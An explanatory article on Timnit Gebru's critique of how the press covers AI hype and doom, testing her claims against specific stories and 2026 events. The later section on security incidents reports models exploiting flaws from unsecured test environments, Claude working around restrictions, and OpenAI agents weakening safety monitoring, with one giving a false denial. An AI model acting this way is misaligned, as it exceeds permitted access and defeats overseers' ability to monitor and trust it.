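# Timnit Gebru's critique of press coverage of AI hype and existential risk

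## Who Timnit Gebru is and what she says the press gets wrong

Timnit Gebru is an Ethiopian-born computer scientist who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) systems harm people. She founded and runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Since at least 2022 she has also criticized how journalists write about AI hype and existential risk. AI hype means claims, hopeful or fearful, that overstate what AI systems can do or will soon do. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. She argues that reporters repeat what AI companies say about their products and publicize predictions of extinction, while neglecting present harms such as discrimination, errors, pollution and exploitative work from systems already in use.

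### Career and the dispute with Google

Gebru left her home because of war and moved to the United States, where she trained as an electrical engineer and earned her doctorate in Stanford University's AI Lab. She told this story to Paris Marx, host of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, in *Don't Fall for the AI Hype*, an interview from the first months after ChatGPT's release. In 2016 she counted five Black people among about 5,500 attendees at a conference in her field, and she later co-founded Black in AI, a nonprofit that supports Black researchers. She and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini wrote *Gender Shades*, which measured how often commercial facial analysis software failed on women of color. She joined Google in September 2018 and co-led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell.

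The paper that ended her time at Google was about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict likely sequences of words. In 2020 colleagues at Google were asking her team what to consider before building bigger models. Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist, for a paper she could send them. There was none, so they wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with several co-authors and published it in 2021. They argued that the people harmed by the environmental effects of training such models are rarely the people who benefit, and that text scraped from the internet over-represents those with the most access to it. They also warned that fluent output hides mistakes. One of their examples was a Palestinian man whom police arrested after Facebook's software translated his post "good morning" as "attack them".

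Bender came up with the title. A stochastic parrot is a language model that produces fluent text without understanding it. Gebru explained in The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that a parrot that speaks in whole sentences impresses people although it only repeats what it has heard. The label is based on how the models are trained, which is a separate matter from how much they can do once trained. Gebru's claims about newspapers don't depend on whether the label is accurate.

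In late November 2020, Google executive Megan Kacholia called Gebru into a last-minute video meeting about the paper, as Simonite (2021) recounts in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. Gebru says the company first wanted the paper retracted, then said that removing the Google authors' names would be enough. She refused to do either without discussing how Google had reached its decision, and says Google fired her during her vacation. Google says she resigned, and Amanpour & Co.'s *Fmr. Google Insider on Whistleblowers, Unions and AI Bias* does not resolve the disagreement. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had ignored relevant research, that Gebru had set conditions for staying, and that the company had accepted her resignation instead of meeting them.

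A year later she founded DAIR as a place to "uncover harms without being persecuted". Its staff has included a former Amazon delivery driver who estimated how much pay the company withholds from each worker. Her book *Deep Unlearning: The Rise of AI and the Radicalization of a Tech Idealist* came out in 2026. On September 30 of that year she became one of four recipients of the Right Livelihood Award, a Swedish prize for work toward a more just and peaceful world. The foundation chose them from 200 nominations, according to Associated Press' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026).

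### The argument in four steps

In her interviews, Gebru makes four claims about press coverage, each relying on the one before. They are different kinds of claims, so evidence for one may not support the next.

Gebru's critique begins with reporters' choice of sources. Discussing a 2022 *New York Times Magazine* article on language models with The Markup, she complained that the journalist had talked to "all these high-up executives" and produced a story about a magical thing. She said that researchers who document harm are short of money and that a single article in a popular outlet can drown out their work. She thinks the press should check power but was adding to Silicon Valley's. Speaking to Marx, she compared the reception of ChatGPT with the earlier celebration of Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company, and of the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried. She accused the established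 media of "giving megaphones to the super powerful".

She was still describing the same experience in November 2026, to the journalist Gil Duran. In Duran's *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Nerd Reich, she recalled telling reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist" and being asked how she knew. She answered that they were asking the wrong person. In other words, whoever announces a godlike machine should have to prove it, and a reporter who asks the doubter for proof is already treating the announcement as the normal view.

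That rule is sound for a company's claims about a product on sale, but it helps less with a forecast. Nobody can demonstrate today whether a dangerous machine will exist in ten years, so a reporter has to ask both those who expect one and those who don't for their reasons. The anecdote also doesn't include the name of a reporter or outlet, so it shows how Gebru experiences interviews but is little evidence of how common such interviews are.

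Researchers can check Gebru's claim about newsroom practice. A content analysis can count how often a sample of stories quotes executives, independent researchers, data workers and people whom AI systems have harmed. Interviews with journalists can show why they choose their sources. Evidence that independent critics appear about as often as executives, or that reporters routinely test what executives tell them, would count against her claim. Sorting sources only by employer would miss some of the people she criticizes, because she also objects to people outside the companies who share their outlook. She names Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn among the rich backers of AI who talk of extinction. To identify this group, researchers would have to look at funding and stated views as well as job titles. In the conversation with Marx, Gebru acknowledged that coverage of technology had become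 much more critical than it was ten years earlier.

Gebru also objects to anthropomorphic language, which gives software human traits or intentions, as in "the model escaped". She told The Markup that calling these models intelligent allows companies "to relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems". She explained to Marx that once people believe a system has its own agency, they watch the system and stop watching the firm that built it, the customer that deployed it and the regulator that allowed it. Any failure then looks like an act of the machine that nobody could have foreseen. She blames marketing departments and the press for this language, but also researchers, who chose names such as "neural network" and "computer vision" that describe what they hoped for, and Hollywood, which gave people the image of the Terminator.

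Gebru calls "AI" primarily a brand. Bender (2026) likewise argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term was a marketing device even in 1956, when John McCarthy and three colleagues needed one name for several unrelated research problems to win a grant. Bender writes that the term still has no precise definition and covers protein prediction, chess programs and chatbots.

A survey experiment could settle whether anthropomorphic language in newspapers shifts blame, which counting how often it appears cannot do. Researchers would give randomly chosen groups two versions of the same incident, one in which "the chatbot lied" and one in which the company's software produced a false statement, and then ask who should answer for it. If both groups blamed the company equally, this part of Gebru's argument would be much weaker, however common the wording. Her account also leaves out a difficulty.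 When software takes a series of actions that no person ordered, a verb such as "accessed" or "deleted" may be the shortest accurate description. A reporter can use it and still name, in the same sentence, the firm that released the software.

Her third claim is about why AI leaders speak of paradise and catastrophe together. Both usually refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to do any intellectual task a person can do, though definitions vary. Gebru told Marx that she does not know what AGI is and that it sounds to her like something that will be God if built correctly and the devil if built wrongly. She told Duran that she hears a coded message in this, that humanity will get utopia if "the good guys" control the machine and an apocalypse if the public does not leave it to them. On this view, the doom narrative, the public story that very powerful AI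 may soon escape control and destroy humanity, makes the product look as impressive as the promises do. She ties the latest warnings to the planned stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic and to the defense contracts that the companies want.

This claim has two parts. The first is that a warning of extinction makes a product sound immensely powerful. An experiment could test this, for example by asking investors or customers to rate a system after reading a warning. The second is that executives issue warnings in order to sell, which is much harder to establish because it concerns motive. Internal messages about publicity would be good evidence, as would a pattern of warnings that intensify before each round of fundraising and stop when they threaten to cost money. The case would be weaker if people with nothing to sell gave similar warnings, or if executives accepted large losses because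 of the risk they described.

Gebru's own accounts give some support to both sincere fear and commercial motive as explanations for the warnings. She says she asked Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change, and that he replied that climate change would not kill every single human while AI could. OpenAI began around that time as a nonprofit, with money from Musk and Thiel. She also compares the fears of such men to their plans for bunkers, which suggests that the fears are sincere, if self-absorbed. A sincere fear can also be commercially useful. But she told Duran both that the companies' coming stock market listings had encouraged the alarming talk and that the companies were now using that talk as an excuse not to list. If listing and not listing both count as signs of a commercial motive, the companies' conduct cannot be used to test whether they have one. Even proof of that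 motive would not settle whether the warnings are true.

Finally, Gebru argues that amazement at the machine hides from readers the data workers, the often poorly paid people who label, filter and check the data and outputs of AI systems. She described to Marx how services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk let firms pay people pennies for small tasks, and how companies have since raised billions by outsourcing such work. Talk of "the cloud" also hides the data centers and their demand for power and water. In her view, stories about AI as a god or an apocalypse displace coverage of harms like the ones that first drew her to the subject, which were Google software that labeled Black people as gorillas and a program that judges consulted on the likelihood that a defendant would offend again.

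This is a strong claim about effect because it depends on attention being fixed, so that one subject takes it from another. A low number of stories about data workers would not be enough to support it, since newspapers may neglect them for the same reasons they neglect the workers who make clothes or phones. Better evidence would be coverage of present harms falling, or no longer growing, when coverage of extinction rises. If newspapers expanded their AI reporting and published more about both, the claim that one displaces the other would be wrong about news coverage, though it might still be true of readers' concern or lawmakers' time.

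Gebru offers a second explanation for why lawmakers leave harms unregulated, and it has little to do with doom. In her account, legislatures are too slow even when they are thinking about the right harms. She told Marx that legislators were still working on face recognition while the companies had moved on to generating images, as if they were regulating horse carriages after the arrival of cars.

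### From the doom narrative to regulatory capture

Gebru concludes that all this serves regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is meant to oversee. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, describe it as industry co-opting regulation so that private welfare comes before public welfare. Gebru made the case on October 1, 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*. She said Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when the public ought to be discussing faulty and unreliable products. They then, she said, lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" and so avoid liability under existing laws. In her reading, the doom narrative helps them because it presents the machine as something new and uncanny that only its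 makers are fit to control, rather than as a defective product covered by ordinary law.

She therefore told The Markup in 2022 that she wanted a law requiring companies to prove they have tested their products for harmful effects before release, as drug makers must. In her earlier research, she had proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those engineers consult before they put a component into a circuit. She concluded that firms would not do this work voluntarily, since it means hiring more people and releasing products later.

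Gebru had an obvious example in the voluntary safety standards that President Trump and the heads of several technology companies, including Musk and Amodei, signed at the White House two days before the Democracy Now! interview. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, notes that the document leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. That is close to the outcome Gebru describes, but it is less clear whether fear produced it. In the remarks that Goodman (2026) reproduces in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Trump praised the executives and spoke of keeping America's lead, but did not mention extinction.

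The journalist Karen Hao gave better support on Democracy Now!, where she described an AI executive's appearance before the US Senate. When senators asked about jobs, copyright and the environment, he talked instead about AI systems that might one day break out of data centers. By Hao's account, the senators then turned from current regulation to future regulation. She added that under Trump the same man argued instead that strict rules would mean losing the race with China. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found that companies most often use arguments like this later one, saying that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape, or goes against the national interest. Companies can evidently pursue regulatory capture without the doom narrative, so it is one tool among several and probably not the main one.

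Hype without doom can have the same effect. The example Gebru gave Marx was the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft. Companies were lobbying to exempt general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Under such an exemption, she argued, OpenAI could let the public believe it had built something godlike, tell customers in the small print not to use it for anything high-risk, and leave any who did so liable.

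Others also say that AI companies use fear to lobby, but they disagree about what the lobbying achieves. Ringer (2026), in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, is close to Gebru and accuses companies of trying to "launder responsibility" for their tools. David Sacks, a technology investor who became Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", in a statement quoted in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. He said the fear had caused a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups, whereas Gebru thinks it leaves the companies with too little regulation. Lobbying records, and comparisons of companies' proposals with the rules governments later adopted, could show which of them is closer to the truth.

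## Stories she challenged from 2021 to 2025, and the replies

Gebru aimed much of her criticism at particular stories, so readers can compare it with what the journalists wrote. Her best-documented disputes began in April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT, and continued until 2023, when signatories of an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause their work.

### The New York Times Magazine on GPT-3

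In April 2022 The New York Times Magazine published an article of almost 10,000 words by Steven Johnson, an author of popular books about science and technology. The article was about GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had begun to offer to outside developers in 2020. Johnson listed its four themes in *The Writing On The Wall*, an issue of his newsletter, Adjacent Possible: how a program learns by predicting the next word, whether that can produce an understanding of the world, whether bias and falsehood are unavoidable in such programs, and what kind of organization should release them.

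In The Markup that May, Gebru criticized this article for relying on executives. She said that Johnson had treated language models as "some magical intelligent being rather than an artifact created by humans". She recommended a blog post that Bender had spent a weekend writing to answer the article point by point.

She was right that Johnson talked to executives. He quoted four leaders of OpenAI (Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati) and two people from Google. But he also quoted Bender twice, as well as three other skeptics, the emeritus New York University professor Gary Marcus, Meredith Whittaker of the watchdog group AI Now, and the scientist Melanie Mitchell. He summarized the stochastic parrots paper, gave both accounts of Gebru's departure from Google, and called the paper "essential reading" in his newsletter. Still, the executives are more prominent in the article.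 Johnson had lunch with Altman, visited Sutskever at OpenAI's offices, and described Sutskever's long pauses for thought, while Bender and Marcus answered him by email. He quoted no data workers and nobody harmed by a language model.

The charge that Johnson made AI sound like magic is also partly fair. He called OpenAI's supercomputer in Iowa "a wonder of modern technology" and wrote that GPT-3's first answers sent a shiver down his spine. He compared the program to a child prodigy and wrote that humanity had "finally met another magician". But he also explained how people had built it. During training, the program guesses a missing word, and the software strengthens the connections that led to the right guess and weakens the others. He also said that language models are not conscious.

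Bender published a list of questions for reporters in The Seattle Times that same month. Copernicus (2022), a contributor to an online forum, quotes the passage, which does not name Johnson. She wrote that every "puff piece" about GPT-3's supposed intelligence lends credence to other products, such as software purported to identify criminals. She wanted reporters to ask which patterns in the training data would repeat old harms, what would happen to people subjected to a system's decisions, who benefits, and how such systems concentrate power. Johnson's article dealt at length with the training data, including GPT-3's racist outputs and OpenAI's attempt to correct them with hand-picked texts. He also worried that a small group of executives and investors would make decisions for everyone. He wrote much less about the people subjected to the systems' decisions. He noted that OpenAI's license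 barred customers from using the software to decide who gets credit, a job or housing, but did not pursue the matter.

Johnson answered Gebru on Twitter that taking language models seriously "is not just 'AI hype.'" He defended himself at greater length in 2024 on The Vergecast, a technology podcast. He said the article had addressed many objections and taken them very seriously, which is accurate. He also remembered his argument as "forget about AGI", which is less accurate, because he had written that emergent intelligence in these models might suggest a path to AGI and had quoted Altman's hope that it would emerge slowly.

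By 2025 he was more combative. In Freethink's *Google AI exec*, the transcript of a public conversation, he called the article the most controversial piece he had ever written and said the one mistake would be to dismiss the technology as "just stochastic parrots". He had pitched the Times a story about OpenAI's unusual corporate structure, part nonprofit and part business, but after trying GPT-3 he decided the software was the bigger story.

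The charge that Johnson's forecasts were hype fails if hype means exaggerating what was coming. He wrote that people might soon ask a language model complicated questions instead of reading through a list of links, and that such software could take over customer support and some programming. Most of these forecasts were conditional, and much of what he described has since happened. Gebru's objections to his sources and tone may still hold.

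Two managers at Google Labs read Johnson's article and invited him to help build a research tool that became the company's NotebookLM. By August 2022 he was working there. He says the offer came after publication, so it is not evidence that Google influenced what he wrote. But his later defenses of the article come from a Google employee. The offer also gives some weight to Gebru's worry about incentives, since admiring coverage led to a job at the company she had left in a dispute over a critical paper.

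### The engineer who believed a chatbot was sentient

On June 11, 2022, The Washington Post published *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), about Blake Lemoine, who believed that Google's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Tiku reported that Lemoine had signed up to test whether LaMDA produced hateful or discriminatory text. After talking with it about religion, personhood and the laws of robotics, he decided that it was a person. He told Tiku that he had reached this conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist, and had then tried to prove it with experiments. Google rejected his evidence and put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules.

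Tiku did not present Lemoine's belief as fact. A Google spokesman told her there was no evidence for it and a good deal against it, and both Bender and Margaret Mitchell disputed it. Tiku herself wrote that such models rely on recognizing patterns and have no intent. She printed an exchange in which LaMDA's output compared being turned off to death, followed immediately by Mitchell's reaction that she saw a computer program, not a person. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, the answer was no. When she asked for bold ideas about climate change, it produced advice to eat less meat and carry reusable bags. She did, however, end with Lemoine's message to 200 colleagues that LaMDA was "a sweet kid", to which nobody replied.

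Six days later the Post ran Gebru and Mitchell's (2022) op-ed about the affair, *We Warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient*. They accepted Tiku's report as confirmation of a risk they had described in the stochastic parrots paper, that people see a mind behind fluent text. They feared that excitement about sentience would distract from known faults. In one study, for example, GPT-3 completed "Two Muslims walked into a" with something violent 66 times out of 100. They mainly blamed technology leaders who hinted at machine consciousness, but added that the media had "too often embraced the hype" and urged reporters to hold power to account "rather than falling for the bedazzlement of seemingly magical AI systems".

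As an example of media hype, they quoted two phrases from a 2022 briefing in The Economist about "foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. One was the headline, *Huge “foundation models” are turbo-charging AI progress*. The other, from the body, was the claim that some of the models' emerging properties "border on the uncanny". The briefing appeared on the same day as Tiku's report.

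These are weak examples of hype. The headline is a claim about the pace of progress, which has been very fast since. The Economist also gave a technical reason for the excitement. Most earlier AI systems did one job each, while developers could move the new ones between types of problem fairly easily. The briefing fits Gebru's complaint about sources better, because it quotes Jack Clark on AI's move "into its industrial age", and he co-founded Anthropic, which was building such models.

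Two days earlier, the same magazine had run a clearer example, an article by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president and one of the two managers who had dismissed Lemoine's evidence. Agüera y Arcas argued, in Tiku's summary, that neural networks were striding toward consciousness, and wrote that he had "felt the ground shift" under his feet as he talked to LaMDA. Gebru and Mitchell treated the article as a case of an executive misleading the public. An editor had also decided to let him describe his employer's product with no reporter in between.

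Whether Tiku amplified Lemoine's claim depends on whether amplifying means spreading a claim or supporting it. She certainly spread it, and the story soon reached late-night television. But at least some of the later coverage was skeptical. WBUR (2022) interviewed Bender as a critic of the claim. Metz (2022), in *A.I. Is Not Sentient. Why Do People Say It Is?*, told readers of The New York Times that robots cannot think or feel, whatever their builders want to believe. Even a careful report could leave some people believing that machines have minds, because they may remember a striking claim and forget the denial printed beside it. The articles alone cannot show whether this happened, since that depends on what readers took from them.

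Tiku also had a good reason to publish. Google had just suspended an employee who had accused it of unethical conduct and taken his complaint to the staff of a congressional committee. If reporters had ignored him because his belief was implausible, only Google would have judged his complaint. The episode also doesn't fit easily with the idea that companies encourage such stories to make their products look powerful. Google's spokesman told Tiku that it made no sense to anthropomorphize current chatbots, although one of the company's vice presidents had been less careful in The Economist.

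### Data workers and the essay in Noema

Gebru returned to the LaMDA story in October 2022 in *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema written with two colleagues from DAIR: Adrienne Williams, the former Amazon driver, and Milagros Miceli, who studies data workers. The three argue that news outlets are drawn to the same stories of rogue machines as Hollywood, and give the attention Lemoine received as their example. Meanwhile, they write, millions of underpaid people keep the real systems running.

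They trace this work to ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that researchers released in 2009. Labeling a million images had been impractical until Amazon Mechanical Turk let researchers divide the job among a thousand strangers. In 2012 a program trained on ImageNet beat every rival by a wide margin at recognizing objects, and methods that need huge amounts of labeled data became standard. The essay's later examples include workers who earn as little as $1.46 an hour after tax, moderators in Kenya who have 50 seconds to judge a violent video of any length, and people whom some startups hire to impersonate chatbots.

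Williams and colleagues ask journalists to connect these conditions to the products readers use, and to explain why readers should care about a data annotator in Syria or a closely watched delivery driver in the United States. They think shaming companies can work, because a company that loses public goodwill may lose revenue. They also want journalists and researchers "to stop misleading the public with narratives of fully autonomous machines".

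The essay contains much more evidence about working conditions than about the press. One widely discussed story does not show what news outlets usually cover. The essay also quotes Time magazine on the Kenyan moderators, so at least one large outlet was already doing the reporting it called for. Time later revealed that OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers $2 an hour to label offensive material for training ChatGPT. Columbia Journalism Review's *How to report better on artificial intelligence* mentions that investigation and advises reporters to look into companies' labor practices.

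The public radio station KQED also had Gebru and Williams on air to discuss the essay, and Democracy Now! covered data workers in August 2026. Williams and Miceli still wrote, in a later article for the Social Science Research Council, that mainstream media "hardly ever discuss" how far AI depends on human decisions. A handful of investigations and broadcasts doesn't contradict that, since they may be a tiny share of everything published about AI.

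Measuring how much the press neglects the workers behind AI would also require deciding who those workers are. Williams and colleagues include warehouse staff and delivery drivers as well as the people who label data, because software monitors all of them and their work supplies data for future systems. They report 18.3 injuries per 100 Amazon drivers in 2021, up nearly 40 percent in a year. By their definition, a newspaper investigation of those injuries is coverage of the workers behind AI. Someone who counted only labelers and moderators would classify it as ordinary labor reporting and find more neglect.

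The authors also say that talk of sentient machines "only distracts us" from holding companies accountable for exploitative labor. Their own essay is a small counterexample, because they deliberately open with the sensational LaMDA story to introduce readers to the neglected story of the data workers.

### The 2023 letter calling for a pause

In March 2023 Elon Musk and more than 1,000 others signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause what they called an "out of control race" to train more powerful systems. They warned that "non-human minds" might outsmart people and that humanity risked losing control of its civilization. This was the doom narrative, and Musk is one of the rich men Gebru accuses of spreading it. On March 31 Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who are listed as authors on the stochastic parrots paper, published a joint reply.

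Three days later, Bender took her objection to the business program Marketplace. In *Do we have an AI hype problem?* (2023), she argued that people should worry more about the harm that AI was already causing. The presenters introduced the letter with its most alarming phrases and then interviewed Bender, who criticized it, so the program did not repeat the letter's prediction uncritically.

A narrower version of Gebru's complaint still applies. The signatories had chosen the subject, and Bender got airtime to discuss present harms by responding to them. Reporters could hardly have ignored a letter with so many prominent signatories, but they could have covered the same harms when there was no such letter. Whether they usually did is a better test of Gebru's argument than how they handled the letter.

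The letter also fits poorly with her view that warnings of catastrophe serve as marketing. It asked laboratories to pause training of their most advanced systems, which would have delayed the leading companies and cost them money. Some signatories may have hoped to catch up during a pause, but that motive is different from wanting to make a finished product look impressive.

### From single stories to the press as a whole

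Other critics have found the faults that Gebru describes. Loewinger, a public radio reporter, accused technology journalists in *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine* of falling for Silicon Valley's claims "time and time again", first about the gig economy and then about AI. For *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined more than 50 stories from five publications. One of their examples is a Financial Times article from November 2021 about a product for monitoring students during remote exams. The reporter quoted almost nobody except the product's creators and did not mention that students and senators had criticized such software for bias and surveillance. The article fits Gebru's complaint about sources more closely than Johnson's does, and it is not about extinction.

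Examples like these prove that a fault exists and help explain how it works, but they cannot show how common it is, because critics tend to pick stories that annoyed them and have little to write about when a reporter did the job well. Even 50 stories yield a reliable rate only if researchers choose them at random and apply the same rules to each. The skeptical reports on LaMDA are also selected examples, so they do not establish that most coverage was skeptical. A single story can still disprove a sweeping claim. Tiku's report, which includes Bender and Mitchell, refutes the claim that major newspapers shut these critics out.

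The text of an article also can't show why an editor wanted it. Gebru emphasizes journalists' deference to powerful people, but publishers now have financial interests in AI too. In a 2025 interview with Columbia Journalism Review, the journalist Max Read discussed publishers that license their articles to OpenAI, including Vox Media. The New York Times, by contrast, is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. If money shaped coverage, publishers with such deals should cover OpenAI less critically than the Times does. Testing that would require comparing many stories from both groups, from before and after the deals.

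## Her reading of the summer 2026 coverage, checked against events

On September 22, 2026, MIT Technology Review published "Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype", in which Gebru and Bender criticized several months of coverage. The essay's Japanese edition, *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, starts at the end of April, when Anthropic claimed that its model Claude Mythos was better than most security experts at finding flaws in software. Next came a hacking incident involving OpenAI models at Hugging Face, whose site developers use to share AI models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar incidents, Anthropic proudly and Meta grudgingly, according to Gebru and Bender. Anthropic and OpenAI each announced mathematical breakthroughs. Finally, Jacob Coxon, an engineer, resigned from Anthropic and warned online that it and OpenAI were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and gambling with everyone's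 fate.

Gebru and Bender say the media covered all these events breathlessly, and many reports repeated the companies' anthropomorphic language. They ask whether the public was watching a series of civilization-changing breakthroughs or only marketing. In their view, experts who examined the events found much less than the coverage suggested. The summary above bianet's Turkish translation, *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), repeats Gebru's older complaint that words such as "superintelligence" shift responsibility from the company to its product.

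Television's treatment of Coxon supports the charge of breathlessness. Gary Marcus, one of the skeptics Johnson had quoted in 2022, described Anderson Cooper looking worried as Coxon told him that the human species might not exist in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepted that Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, could testify to what people there were thinking. But he considered Coxon's other statements speculative or outside his expertise, and complained that the media "too rarely distinguishes" between the two kinds of statement. An interviewer can make this distinction without first deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

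Other outlets were already skeptical. By mid-May the BBC had published "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them", which reported the view that frightening claims are a form of marketing. The article quoted Bender on a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", a comment that Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reproduces. So one of the world's largest news organizations had presented much of the essay's argument four months before the essay appeared.

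### The security incidents

Gebru described the Hugging Face incident at more length in *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻). She said that OpenAI's researchers had trained models to exploit security flaws and then tested them, and that the models did what they had been trained to do. She said the models should never have had that kind of internet access in a proper sandbox, a sealed-off space for running software that might do damage. She thought it absurd to present this as a superpowerful AI on the loose, and wanted people to ask why the testers had not secured the environment.

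The companies' descriptions fit the core of her account. OpenAI reported a security incident in a model evaluation, and Anthropic reported incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. On October 9 Anthropic disclosed further cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. It then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic could have taken that precaution before the incidents, which supports Gebru's complaint about basic safety practice.

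Her explanation works less well for some of the later disclosures. Anthropic's October cases came from internal use of Claude as well as from evaluations, and in most of them Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. On October 20 OpenAI described two cases involving agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. The agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then produced a false denial. According to ABC News, OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

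A missing sandbox explains how software could reach a real system, but not why it got around a restriction once there. An agent that does useful work also can't stay sealed off, because customers want it to use their files and accounts. Gebru could fairly answer that the companies chose the training that led to this behavior, but then the fault goes beyond careless network security. Companies do not yet know how to train agents that reliably stop at a restriction, which is one of the problems that people who fear a loss of control have warned about.

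Her account also implies some ability in the models, because how strong a sandbox has to be depends on what is inside it. A model that can break into another company's systems needs much more containment than one that can't. The testers may have been careless and the model also very capable. The incidents are therefore some evidence that models can exploit real flaws, though they do not establish Anthropic's specific claim that Mythos outperformed most experts. The computer scientist Cal Newport took a position close to Gebru's on that claim in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, proposing that readers almost entirely discount what AI companies say about their own models until outsiders can verify it.

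Gebru doubts that the usual outside evaluators are independent enough to examine the companies. She told The Paper that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had not done a real audit of the incidents. She said that its backers include Jaan Tallinn, who also led an early investment round in Anthropic, and that its staff move in the same circles as the companies' employees. She wanted experienced cybersecurity specialists to examine the companies instead.

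Ten days after the interview appeared, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and suspected that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. An evaluator that simply protected Anthropic would hardly have published such criticism. Gebru's other objection still applies, because METR asked the kind of questions that people worried about extinction ask, and a network security specialist might have asked different ones.

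### One headline, rewritten

In June 2026 Bender and the researcher Nanna Inie published advice on how to discuss AI without giving it human traits, in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter that Bender helps write. Scientific American's August headline *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* shows what such advice can and cannot fix. OpenAI had announced ten AI-generated advances in mathematics, and some mathematicians objected to how the company had gone about them.

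Taken literally, the headline makes no sense, because a breakthrough cannot commit misconduct. Readers can tell from it whose results are in dispute and that experts object, but not who broke the rules. That could be the software, the staff who prepared the results or the managers who approved their release. The article then opens with the claim that OpenAI's newest chatbot "seems to be lagging far behind humans in its academic rigor", which puts the blame on the software.

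With the company as the actor, the headline becomes "OpenAI committed research misconduct in its latest math work, experts say". Readers now know who decided what to publish and when, and who should answer the mathematicians. But they no longer learn that a model generated the results, which is why the story was news. It also sounds more like an accusation of deliberate wrongdoing, when the staff may have passed on a fault they hadn't noticed. A third version, "OpenAI broke research standards with AI-generated math, experts say", avoids most of these problems. The article's subheading was already close to this, since it began by saying OpenAI had released ten AI-generated results.

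The original headline misplaces agency in the way Gebru and Bender describe, but the story is hostile to OpenAI, so such wording is a poor sign of whether a reporter has been taken in by hype. A rewritten headline can also mislead. "OpenAI weakened its safety monitoring" would be misleading for the October 20 disclosure because it suggests that someone at the company decided to do so, when, oddly, nobody gave the order. "OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring" avoids that suggestion and still makes clear that the agents belong to OpenAI.

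### Mathematics

Gebru and Bender also argued that the summer's mathematical results turned out to be less novel than they had first looked, once experts examined them. Others had been cautious about an earlier result, an OpenAI model's disproof in May of Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, Marcus called that result "clearly impressive" but advised skepticism, and published Newport's list of its limitations. The Decoder reported in May that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

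"Not novel" can mean several things, but the solution to an open problem is new by definition, even when the method borrows from earlier work, as most human mathematics does. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. That result was new, and the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force, meaning by trying every possibility.

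The essay's doubts are more convincing when they concern credit. On September 8 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denied seeing that work. If Buckmaster is right, the proof is still correct, but a report that presents the idea as the machine's own credits the wrong party.

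Much bigger results followed within two months of the essay. On October 6 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximation is as hard as exactly solving some of the hardest problems in computing. According to Scott Aaronson's October account, "The Mathocalypse", Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. Later that month AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic reported that its model found the core algorithm with no human input.

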